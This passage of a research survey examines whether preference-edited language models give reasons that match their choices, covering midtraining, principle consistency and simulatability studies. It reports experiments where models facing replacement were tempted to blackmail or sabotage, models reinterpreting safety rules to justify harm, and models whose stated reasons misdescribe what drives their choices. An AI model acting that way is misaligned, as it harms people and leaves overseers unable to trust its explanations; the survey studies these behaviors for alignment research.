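| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

The pattern need not be a bias, since a reasoner with good grounds for an answer should need a stronger argument to abandon it and may have less to say about the alternatives. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning with ten unedited models and found that the models did not appear to reason in the same motivated way as people, which is also some reason for caution. But those models may have had no political side to defend, whereas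 a preference edit gives a model something to favor.

If stronger preferences do lead to more one-sided reasoning, an edited model should bend principles most on the items where the edit worked best. Howe and Carroll found that ratings of motivated reasoning rose as training continued, which fits this prediction, but they did not measure how strongly the model favored each option before it reasoned. Bare-choice training makes this easy to measure, because the probability of printing "A" or "B" gives the strength of the preference on each item. Researchers could place the same opposing principle before items where the edited model picks the later payment with 55% probability and items where it does so with 99%, then compare how often it bends the principle in each group.

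## One principle or a separate reason for each choice

An edited model that bends a principle still cites that principle every time, but another model might give a new reason for each choice. Suppose the edited payment model takes the later payment on three questions in a row. It could give the same reason each time, that a larger sum is worth waiting for. Or it could give three different reasons: that the extra $250 is worth ten months, that money arriving in spring will be harder to waste, and that $1,200 is an easier sum to budget with than $870. Support agreement is perfect either way because every reason favors the chosen option, but only the repeated reason gives a developer much idea of what the model learned from the edit.

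A stable principle is a single consideration that the model cites across many items and that determines its choices on them. An item-specific reason appears on only one or a few items and doesn't affect the model's choices on others where it would apply equally well. A model can also meet only half the definition of a stable principle. For example, it might cite the larger sum every time but choose by date, or choose the larger sum every time but give a different reason on each item.

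A principle must also be able to count against an option, which rules out empty reasons such as "It is the better choice overall."

### What the choices leave open

Choices nearly always underdetermine the principle behind them, meaning that several explanations fit the choices equally well. Someone who prefers cream cheese to Brie may care about price, country of origin or mildness, or may just like cream cheese. The same is true of the payment model's training, where choosing the larger sum and choosing the later date give the same letter in every example.

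More data of the same kind does not distinguish between the two rules. If the later payment is also the larger one in every training question, choosing the later payment and choosing the larger one fit the data equally well, whether there are ten questions or ten thousand. When the rules conflict, the model's choice depends on its earlier training and on which rule is easier to learn.

This limits what anyone can infer from a reason that agrees with the trained choices. If the edited model's stated reason is that it values larger sums, its choices on the training items cannot confirm or refute that reason.

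### Two values from the same cheeses

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that the same choices can fit different principles. A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. Midtraining comes between pretraining on a huge body of general text and the fine-tuning that shapes the model's behavior. Li and colleagues wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One based them on a preference for affordable, accessible things, and the other on a preference for things associated with American culture.

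They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on synthetic documents discussing the first spec and another copy on documents discussing the second. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts, which expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The transcripts were consistent with either value, and also with a taste in cheese that reflected no broader value.

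The two models also made different choices on subjects other than cheese. The affordability model consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the other model took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies given the documents but no cheese training showed their value less strongly, which suggests that the cheese training contributed to these results.

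The models therefore met half of the definition, since a single value guided their choices in areas the fine-tuning did not cover. The experiment scored preferences and opinions, so it does not show whether the models would also cite that value when asked why they prefer cream cheese. The documents also gave the models a reason before they learned the choices. Bare-choice training supplies no reason, so any principle an edited model attaches to its new choices has to come from what it learned earlier.

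Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and asked a stricter question. The documents might make a model more pro-American whether or not it ever learns about cheese. In that case the value and the cheese preferences would exist side by side, and the value would not be the reason for the preferences. To separate the two possibilities, they measured how often each model expressed a value under four training conditions and calculated

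interaction = (documents and cheese) − (cheese only) − (documents only) + (neither)

Suppose a model makes the affordable choice 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with cheese training only, 65% with the documents only and 85% with both (invented figures). If the separate effects of 5 and 15 points simply added together, the model would make that choice 70% of the time with both. The remaining 15 points are the interaction, the extra effect of combining the two kinds of training.

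Six of the twelve interactions that Baines and colleagues measured were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The interactions were also inconsistent within models, and the model with the largest interaction for each value had almost none for the other. Llama had the largest for the American value, at 16 points, and Mistral's Nemo had the largest for affordability, at about 20 points. In three models, the copies trained on the pro-America documents were more pro-American without the cheese training than with it.

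Baines and colleagues' version may understate the effect, because they had to reconstruct some of the original materials and trained each model once, while Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. Their result still weakens the natural reading of the cheese result. Documents about a value can clearly change a model's values, but the evidence that the model then treats the value as the principle behind its trained choices is less consistent.

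### Explained rules

Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining a rule changes how models use it. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third broke them into many detailed subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the amount of training data was the same for all three. They then put the trained models in scenarios where an AI agent running a company's email learns that it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent this.

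Some models trained on the bare rules reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions, much like the models that bent their principles in earlier experiments. Li and colleagues call this policy misuse:

| Spec used in training | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations of their values | 2% | 0% |

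The two longer specs were the same length, so length cannot explain why explanations did better than subrules. Explaining a rule's purpose may make a model less likely to interpret the rule in a way that defeats that purpose. Both longer specs may also have made the models misbehave less, leaving fewer harmful actions to justify. If the percentages count all responses, and not only the harmful ones, this would account for part of the drop.

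### Whether the reasons did the work

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project on Anthropic's own models, led by Kutasov, who also worked on the midtraining study. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It gave in 22% of the time on average. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

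Next, they generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to oppose deception and to accept that humans make the final decision. They removed the instructions before training and again kept only responses that resisted the temptation. The new responses more often discussed the assistant's ethics and values openly. Training on the best set reduced misaligned behavior to about 3%.

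Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions". They use "reasons" to mean the explanation that the assistant writes for the user, since they had turned off its separate reasoning mode. They found similar results after cutting a subset of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each, so the better dataset's advantage was not simply due to its size.

But the extra instructions changed more than the reasons. In one of the improved responses, the assistant plans to finish its urgent work, document the situation openly and object through proper channels, none of which appears in a response that only declines to cheat. The model may have learned from the reasons, from these additional actions or from a generally more careful manner.

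The same problem affects their other main dataset, in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice produced as much improvement as training on a much larger set of temptation scenarios. When the researchers left out the last step of the process, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution (its description of Claude's intended character), the rate of misaligned behavior rose from about 1% to 19%. The quality of the responses evidently mattered a great deal, but a rewrite can improve the advice as well as the reasoning behind it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either.

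A cleaner experiment would keep every action the same and vary only the text that justifies it. One copy of the model would train on the original reasons, another on reasons taken from unrelated transcripts, and a third on neutral descriptions of the same length. If only the first copy improved much, the improvement would be due to the content of the reasons. The same design would suit the payment model. Every answer would be "B", preceded by a reason about patience, an irrelevant reason, or a description of the two options.

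### When models follow the surface feature

Both of these projects put the intended values into the training text. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), models had to work out a value from choices alone, so the task is more like bare-choice training.

Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. In every choice, a value and a surface feature went together. For instance, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects past errors and behaves the same way for everyone. The final question separated the two. The model had to say whether the user would choose a tool that avoided harm but did not adapt, or one that corrected errors and did adapt.

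Across nine models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3, the predictions followed the value 30% of the time and the surface feature the other 70%. Every model scored below the 50% expected by chance. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made almost no difference, which is expected because every example fits both explanations.

Telling the models to generalize by the underlying value raised the figure to 33%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%, and the written rationales often mentioned the surface feature. Asking an edited model for reasons before it chooses may therefore lead it to give more weight to the less important consideration.

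Some of these predictions may be reasonable. The examples supported both readings equally, and a real user might care more about whether a tool adapts than about how it weighs harm against past errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. The 30% measures which reading the models tend to choose when the evidence is tied.

The study also used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Fine-tuning might produce a different tendency. The models were also predicting someone else's choices, and all of them are now well behind the best available models. Even so, the benchmark results are reasonably consistent with the cheese experiment. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which values the options embodied, the models could match options to values accurately,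 so they seem to have trouble inferring a value that nobody has named, which wasn't necessary in the cheese experiment because the documents named the value.

### Lofty reasons and separate verdicts

A model can also sound principled on every item even if no principle decides its answers. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 unedited models to six moral dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug to save a life. Other language models sorted the responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to abstract universal principles. Of the models' responses, 86% fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people.

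Kasat and colleagues found what they call moral decoupling in some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. These models justified their choices with the abstract principles of stages 5 and 6 but chose actions that better fitted the conventional reasoning of stages 3 and 4. This was a minority pattern. Across all the models, the stage of the reasoning and the choice of action were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

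Assigning a stage to an action is questionable, because Kohlberg's stages describe why people choose, and people at the same stage can choose differently. Someone may refuse to steal the drug because they fear prison or because they respect a universal duty. Some of the decoupling may therefore result from how the researchers classified actions.

The uniformity of the reasons is a more useful finding here. Average stages differed by only a third of a stage between dilemmas, and each model reasoned at nearly the same level on every dilemma. This uniformity concerns only the kind of language the models used, so it doesn't show that they applied a stable principle. An appeal to human dignity, for example, can support either telling a dying patient the truth or sparing them the news. Anyone who counts principles in an edited model's reasons has to record which option each one favors and why,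 because a shared tone would make unrelated reasons look alike.

Evidence from inside models also suggests that the framing of a moral question is partly separate from the verdict it receives. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) tested three unedited models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which judged actions after prompts that emphasized either a social rule or the likely outcomes. One direction in the models' internal activity distinguished the two framings, and a second, almost uncorrelated with the first, distinguished acceptable from unacceptable actions.

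If a model's reasons worked the same way, an edit could change its verdicts without changing its style of argument. But Shi's first direction represents how someone frames the question, and it did not track a model's spontaneous style of reasoning. The dataset also balanced framings against verdicts, which made the two classifiers trained on it more likely to find separate directions. Although the two directions were separable, steering along the framing direction changed the models' verdicts more than twice as much as steering along random directions did.

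### Pairs on which the principles disagree

A test of an edited model can start by counting principles. Researchers collect a reason for each of, say, 60 held-out choices. A reader who does not know which model wrote them groups together reasons that express the same consideration, even in different words. The shares of the groups then give an effective number of principles:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

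If 80% of the reasons cite the larger sum and 10% cite each of two other considerations, the effective number of reasons is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. If all 60 reasons are different, it is 60. The same count is needed for the pre-edit model as a baseline.

The format of the answers can change the count. Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found only weak correlations between the values that five unedited models expressed in short and long answers, and equally weak correlations between different kinds of long answer. A model asked for one sentence may give only the principle it uses most, while the same model asked for three arguments has to add two more. The two models' counts can therefore be compared only when both answer in the same format, and preferably in more than one.

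The second part of the test uses diverging pairs, which are pairs of options on which the candidate principles recommend different choices. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, use scenarios of this kind, in which exactly two actions are possible and each of two values recommends a different one. For the payment model, the candidates might include a rule that waits only if the later payment is at least 20% larger:

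| Options | Take the larger sum | Take the later payment | Wait only for at least 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 today or $850 in ten months | $850 | $850 | $850 |
| $900 today or $850 in ten months | $900 | $850 | $900 |
| $800 today or $840 in ten months | $840 | $840 | $800 |

We learn nothing from the first pair because it resembles the training data. The second identifies a model that prefers later payments, and the third identifies one that requires a decent return. A real test would use many pairs of each type and swap the letters half the time. If the model always cites the larger sum and takes it on 18 of 20 diverging pairs, luck is a poor explanation, since coin flips would do that well only about twice in 10,000 attempts.

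Suppose the model cites the larger sum on ordinary items, but on one of these pairs it takes $850 over $900 and says that a delay helps people save. It has found a new reason to fit a choice that contradicts its usual principle. If it takes the $850 but still cites the larger sum, the principle it cites does not determine its choices.

Candidates should include the considerations the model cites, surface features such as the position of an option, and values that the edit may have changed by accident. Liu and colleagues trained models on single values from a set of 66 and measured how this changed the models' adherence to the others. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the models' internal activity as they applied the values predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45.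 A researcher who lists only values that sound related to patience could easily miss one that the edit changed.

### Reciting one principle and choosing by another

Baines and colleagues ran a version of the diverging-pairs test in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. One principle, the Charter, is a set of rules about which crews qualify and whose turn it is, with no mention of price. The other, Coin, is to pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents describing clerks who followed one principle or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments where both principles led to the same choice of crew.

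On new assignments where the two principles led to different choices, the Charter model followed the Charter 90% of the time and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This resembles the cheese result, with the advantage that both models faced the same choices.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with assignments that favored the opposing principle. The Charter model followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The answers made up about 2% of the text in each example, so a very small amount of training on choices undid the effect of 190 million tokens of documents.

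The 164 examples barely changed the Charter model's answers in conversation. With or without them, its knowledge of the rules was about the same, it recited them when asked how it would pick a crew, and its answers favored following a rule over making a profit about as often. A researcher who only counted the principles it stated would have found one stable principle in both versions. On the diverging pairs, however, the model usually chose by price rather than by that principle.

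This is some of the clearest evidence that a model's choices can change while the principle it states stays the same. But the questions were general and did not ask the model to explain a particular assignment. It might have mentioned price if shown one of its own choices and asked why. In a related experiment, a Gemma model trained on the Charter documents and then by reinforcement learning reasoned about particular assignments before making them. It often narrowed down the crews using ideas from the Charter, sometimes quoted word for word, and then picked the cheapest one anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

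### Judgment with several principles

A sensible adviser might use more than one principle. Someone whose rent is due tomorrow has good reason to take $600 today, even if they usually prefer to wait. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing past wrongs and avoiding harm, and that they must weigh these case by case when they conflict. Ashkinaze and colleagues drew some of their values from Ross's list for this reason. An adviser can also weigh several considerations in one decision without being confused. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, Claude declines to blackmail the man in charge of shutting it down because doing so would invade his privacy, manipulate him, put its own survival ahead of integrity and set a bad precedent.

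So a model can draw on many considerations and still be consistent, as long as they carry similar weight from one item to the next. Plunkett and colleagues taught GPT-4o the tastes of fictional shoppers. Each shopper cared about five attributes but weighted them the same way in every choice, which made the shopper's behavior as regular as if it had followed a single principle. If a model has enough principles and can rank them freely on each item, no choice would ever count as a violation.

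Gradually varying one consideration can show whether a model weighs several. Baines and colleagues raised the price of the crew that the Charter favored. As the price rose, the model trained only on assignments where the principles agreed kept following the Charter, while the version with 164 conflicting examples followed it much less. The second model may therefore have kept the Charter as one consideration and started to weigh it against cost. If so, the principle it recited still influenced its choices, and its account was faulty because it left out the price.

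Researchers could estimate such trade-offs from half of an edited model's choices and check whether they hold on the other half. They could also test a reason that appears only once. If the payment model takes the $600 and gives as its reason that the user's rent is due tomorrow, they can add the same deadline to twenty other questions where it would normally wait. The model should switch to the early payment on many of them if the deadline affects its choices, but mostly keep choosing the later payment if it made up the reason for one item.

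## Predicting an edited model's new choices from its explanations

If the payment model's explanations describe how it weighs its options, reading them should help someone predict its next choices. Simulatability gain measures this predictive agreement. A predictor, either a person or another model, guesses the payment model's answers to related questions with and without an explanation. The gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it.

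An explanation can score well without being a good reason. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but an accurate account of it would help an auditor work out which harmless requests the model refuses and which harmful ones it answers.

### How the test works

Mayne and colleagues used the following procedure:

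1. A model answers a question, such as whether a certain employee is likely to leave soon, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a related question, for instance about a similar employee who has been at the company longer.
3. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the related question, and guesses how the model will answer the related question.
4. The predictor guesses again with the explanation added.
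5. The model answers the related question, and the researchers score both guesses.

The related questions came mostly from six existing datasets with records of patients, employees, bank customers and so on. The researchers turned each record into a short description and paired it with others that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids the impossible cases that changing features at will can create, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. A seventh dataset contained dilemmas about self-driving cars.

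The predictor sees the original answer in both conditions because the answer is informative by itself. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so one answer revealed most of its behavior. When the researchers left the original answer out of the baseline, this model had the largest gain in its family, although it had the smallest on the standard measure. Showing the answer in both conditions also means an explanation gets no credit for merely repeating it.

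A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value means that they did more harm than good.

### Gains from unedited models' explanations

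The 18 models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The predictors were four of these models and gpt-oss-20b. Explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 72.5% to 82.1%.

The explanations helped partly by reducing the predictors' tendency to predict a different answer whenever the question changed. In cases where the edited model's answer stayed the same, explanations cut the rate at which gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change from 35% to 18%. An explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer sound settled.

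Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was highest for the smallest models. The label also covers some explanations that simply failed to help, since the predictors might have guessed wrong without them.

The results were worst on the dilemmas, the only dataset of the seven that asked models for a value judgment. The average normalized gain there was 6%, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30%, meaning that its explanations made its moral choices harder to predict. This is a reason for caution in using the measure on preferences, which are more like these dilemmas than like medical predictions.

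Explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer were nearly as useful, but the model's own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation was her short time at the company, while Sonnet's was low pay in an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. In the related question, she had a higher degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet again predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they had each model's own explanation and wrong when the explanations were swapped. Such cases can't have been common, because the average advantage was small, at only 0.9 points on the dilemmas.

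### Why other studies found larger or smaller gains

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found a much smaller benefit, using yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. With GPT-4's explanations, the accuracy of 28 participants rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants switched from a right guess to a wrong one because a detail in the explanation sounded relevant. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

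Language models gained far more in the same study, about 30 points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. The weaker one had less knowledge to rely on, so the explanations helped it more. Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern, with gains of about 5 points for their two strongest predictors and 11 to 12 for the others. The scoring may also have inflated the models' gains. The human participants had to guess every time, but the model predictors could apparently decline, which would explain why the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions before it saw any explanations. If so, an explanation that merely led it to guess would have raised its score.

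How much an explanation helps a predictor also depends on its type. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, while reasoning traces raised it by 18 to 24. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models. Those models' explanations helped predictors more than their traces did, although the traces were over five times as long.

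The tasks probably account for this. In the study by Hong and Roth, the predictor had to reproduce the model's exact answer or anticipate that it would decline to answer. A trace might include the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which is enough to settle a later question about when the Eastern office opened. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage. Llama's traces raised the predictor's score by 24 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18 points on those of the other two models. A choice between two payments involves no long passage, so traces may not have the same advantage there.

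Fluency made little difference. Hong and Roth estimated which sentence in the passage most influenced an answer. Quoting that sentence in a fixed template raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while a smooth paraphrase by another model raised it by about 2 points.

### Applying the measure to a preference edit

No published study appears to have measured simulatability gain for a preference edit. Mayne and colleagues came fairly close by measuring the normalized gain in copies of Olmo 3 saved at successive stages of training. The gain rose over the later stages, but the training was general, and the researchers tested each copy's explanations only on that copy's own choices. Guo and colleagues compared a trained model's explanations with both its old and new behavior, but those explanations were themselves predictions, so the study used no outside predictor.

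Adapting the test to the payment model would require three explanations of the same choice. The edited model would choose $850 in ten months over $600 today and explain why, and the pre-edit model and an unrelated model would each explain that choice too. A predictor would then guess the edited model's choices on related pairs with other sums and delays, once without an explanation and once with each of the three.

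Suppose there are 200 related pairs, with these invented results:

| Explanation given to the predictor | Correct guesses | Accuracy | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 70% | | |
| From the edited model | 164 | 82% | 12 points | 40% |
| From the pre-edit model | 142 | 71% | 1 point | 3% |

The edit has evidently changed the explanations in a way that fits the new choices, since the old model's explanation of the same answer is almost useless for predicting them. But this does not show that the edited model has any special information about itself. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, another model's explanations typically gave about nine-tenths of the benefit of the model's own. At that rate, an unrelated model's explanations would bring accuracy to about 81%, and nearly all of the 12-point gain could come from sensible guesses about why someone would wait for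 $850. If the unrelated model's explanations raised accuracy only to 73%, most of the gain would have to come from something particular to the edited model.

On the pairs where the edit changed the choice, the pre-edit model would have taken the $600, so the experimenter has to present the $850 as its answer and ask it to explain. Its explanation may then be poor because it is explaining a choice it would not have made. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem with unedited models by using only substitutes that had chosen the same answer independently. The experimenter should report the pairs where the edit changed the choice separately from those where both versions choose the later payment without prompting.

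Randomness in the edited model's choices also limits the gain. If the model takes the later payment only 60% of the time when the two options are nearly equal to it, no predictor can be sure from an explanation which payment it will choose on a given attempt. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a normalized gain of only 78%. Asking the edited model each related question several times would allow the same maximum to be estimated for it.

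A developer can find out an edited model's next choice by asking it, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this is also true in their own tests. The purpose of predicting the choice from the model's explanations is to check those explanations where the answer is available, and so judge how far to trust them when it isn't.

### How a lagging reason lowers the gain

If an edited model still gives its old reasons, its explanations can make predictions of its choices less accurate. Suppose the edited payment model takes the later payment on 70 of 100 related pairs. A predictor who knows only that the model took the $850 guesses "later" every time and is right 70 times.

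The predictor now also reads the model's explanation, "Money today is safer than a promise about next year." It changes its guess to "earlier" on 40 pairs, mostly those with long delays. The model takes the earlier payment on only 10 of these, so the predictor gains 10 correct guesses and loses 30. Its accuracy falls to 50%, a gain of −20 points and a normalized gain of −67%.

A lagging reason lowers the gain only on pairs where the old value would lead a reader to expect a different choice. If the model explains that "$850 leaves more cash at hand", for example, a predictor may infer that it prefers larger sums and guess well, even though the reason still reflects the old value.

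A model can have a negative gain without any edit, as Gemma 3 12B did on moral dilemmas, so a negative gain after an edit doesn't prove that the model's reasons lag behind its choices. The experimenter also needs to know how well the model's explanations predicted its choices before the edit. If the gain was −20 points both before and after, the edit did not cause the problem.

A more specific check is to use the edited model's explanations to predict the pre-edit model's choices. The predictor should not see either model's original answer here, since the two models may have answered differently. If the explanations make the old choices easier to predict and the new ones harder, they probably reflect the old values. If they make both harder to predict, they are more likely to be confused or made up.

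### Common sense, leaked answers and items that are too similar

Predictors can often guess a choice without any explanation. For example, almost anyone would expect a model to take $5,000 next week over $600 today. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that this kind of prior knowledge dominated when language models predicted the output of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. Yet predictors that saw only the task and the category names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets, so they had evidently guessed many of the classifier's mistakes too.

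Explanations then made little difference, even when they differed greatly in quality. For a classifier that assigned biographies to occupations, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another mainly contrasted it with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". The predictor scored the same on average with either method. These predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so better ones might make more use of explanations.

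Poché and colleagues recommend including more of a model's errors in the test. Preferences can't be wrong, but experimenters can similarly favor pairs where the edited model chooses differently from what a predictor would guess. The random tastes that Plunkett and colleagues gave their fictional shoppers would suit this test well, since common sense doesn't help predict them.

An explanation can also reveal the answer. Researchers sometimes replace category names with labels such as "Class_0" to stop predictors from relying on prior knowledge. Poché and colleagues showed that, with such labels, an "explanation" that only states which category each label stands for outperforms every genuine method they tested. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* avoids such leaks by using only explanations that highlight parts of the input, but this approach can't test reasons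 given in words.

For the payment model, a leak might be "I would take the later payment in any choice like this." The predictor could use that sentence to guess the choice in every related pair, even though it mentions no considerations. One control is to replace the explanation with a fixed sentence, "This model prefers later payments." If accuracy still rises to 82%, the edited model's reasons did not improve the predictions beyond what its general preference for later payments would allow.

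The related pairs can also be too similar to the training data. If the later payment is larger in all of them, the edited model may take it every time, and a predictor could then be right every time by repeating the original answer. Explanations also helped the human participants little when the follow-up question only changed a word such as "all" to "some". They were right 82% of the time without explanations and 84% with them. Similar pairs can also make a false explanation look accurate, so the test should include pairs in which the later payment is smaller, such as $900 today or $850 in ten months.

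An explanation may also be too narrow to predict a model's answers to questions that differ greatly from the original. Mayne and colleagues cite the example of a model that says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. That explanation isn't enough to predict whether the model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't include the weight of a dollar bill. In their tests, the normalized gain fell as the related questions became less similar to the original. An experimenter could therefore change one or two features of a payment at a time and report the gain separately for each distance from the original.

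### Self-ratings and stated preferences

Unedited models' answers to general questions about themselves, such as how patient they are, are a poor guide to the advice they give, although asking an edited model such a question would take much less work than collecting explanations for hundreds of choices. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, reworded statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as claims about the advice a model gives. They then checked whether 25 models' agreement with these claims matched the advice the models gave in realistic scenarios built from the same statements.

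Impulsiveness in these questionnaires includes putting the present ahead of the future, so it is close to what the payment edit changes. All 25 models rated their impulsiveness below the midpoint of a seven-point scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios. The comparison used only scenarios on which people disagreed, where acting at once was often defensible, so a model could recommend it 55% of the time and still reasonably call itself cautious. The self-ratings also often failed to predict how the models ranked against one another on a trait. This is stronger evidence against the self-ratings, because the rankings don't depend on where the midpoint lies.

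More specific preferences predicted advice very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, and used the choices to rank each model's preferences. In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to support. The rankings from this advice correlated with the preference rankings at .94 to .98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, their allocations correlated with their preferences at .80 to .91.

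These figures are high partly because the tasks were so alike. Asking a model which recipient it prefers is nearly the same as asking which one a user should support, and the prompt for advice acknowledged that the decision was subjective. The link was much weaker for other kinds of behavior. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. Preferences had no detectable effect on longer agentic tasks. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models did not write better when a favored outcome was at stake.

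One stated reason in the same experiment would mislead someone predicting the models' choices. The models sometimes refused to give donation advice, and they refused more often when they liked the recipients less. Three of them often explained that giving is a personal decision, a reason that, taken at face value, applies equally to every recipient and so predicts equally frequent refusals. Use of this reason also varied with preference, from 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least-liked quarter of recipients to 96% to 99% of those involving the most-liked quarter.

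A general self-rating also doesn't show when an edited model will depart from its usual choice. If the payment model rates its patience at six out of seven, a predictor can only guess the later payment on every pair. If the model takes the later payment 70% of the time, those guesses will be right 70% of the time, the same as in the example without any explanation. To help the predictor identify when the model will not wait, the experimenter could ask it for a threshold, such as the smallest sum in ten months that it would accept in place of $600 today, and check the answer against choices on either side of it.

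## Whether mismatched reasons show that a change of values is shallow

A developer who finds the edited payment model still talking about ready cash may conclude that the edit only taught it which letter to print. The argument behind that conclusion has three premises:

1. A deep change of values would change the considerations the model acts on.
2. The model's stated reasons express those considerations.
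3. The model's stated reasons did not change.

According to this argument, mismatched reasons show that the change is shallow, meaning that it alters answers on items like the trained ones but will not carry over to new items, formats or tasks.

Part of this conclusion is true by definition. Giving reasons is a task, so an edit that doesn't change the reasons has failed to carry over to at least one task. But the developer already knows that, and wants to know whether the model will go back to choosing the early payment when someone presents the options in a new format or asks for help with a household budget. The argument is useful only if such failures are more likely when the reasons haven't changed.

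### The case for the argument

When a person's reasons don't match their new choices, other people often suspect that the change of values is shallow, and they are often right. If a man starts saving but still says that money is for spending, he may only be reacting to a large bill, and his friends would not be surprised if he stopped saving. Bare-choice training is another reason for suspicion, because it could have taught the model a rule about dates without changing anything else it says about money.

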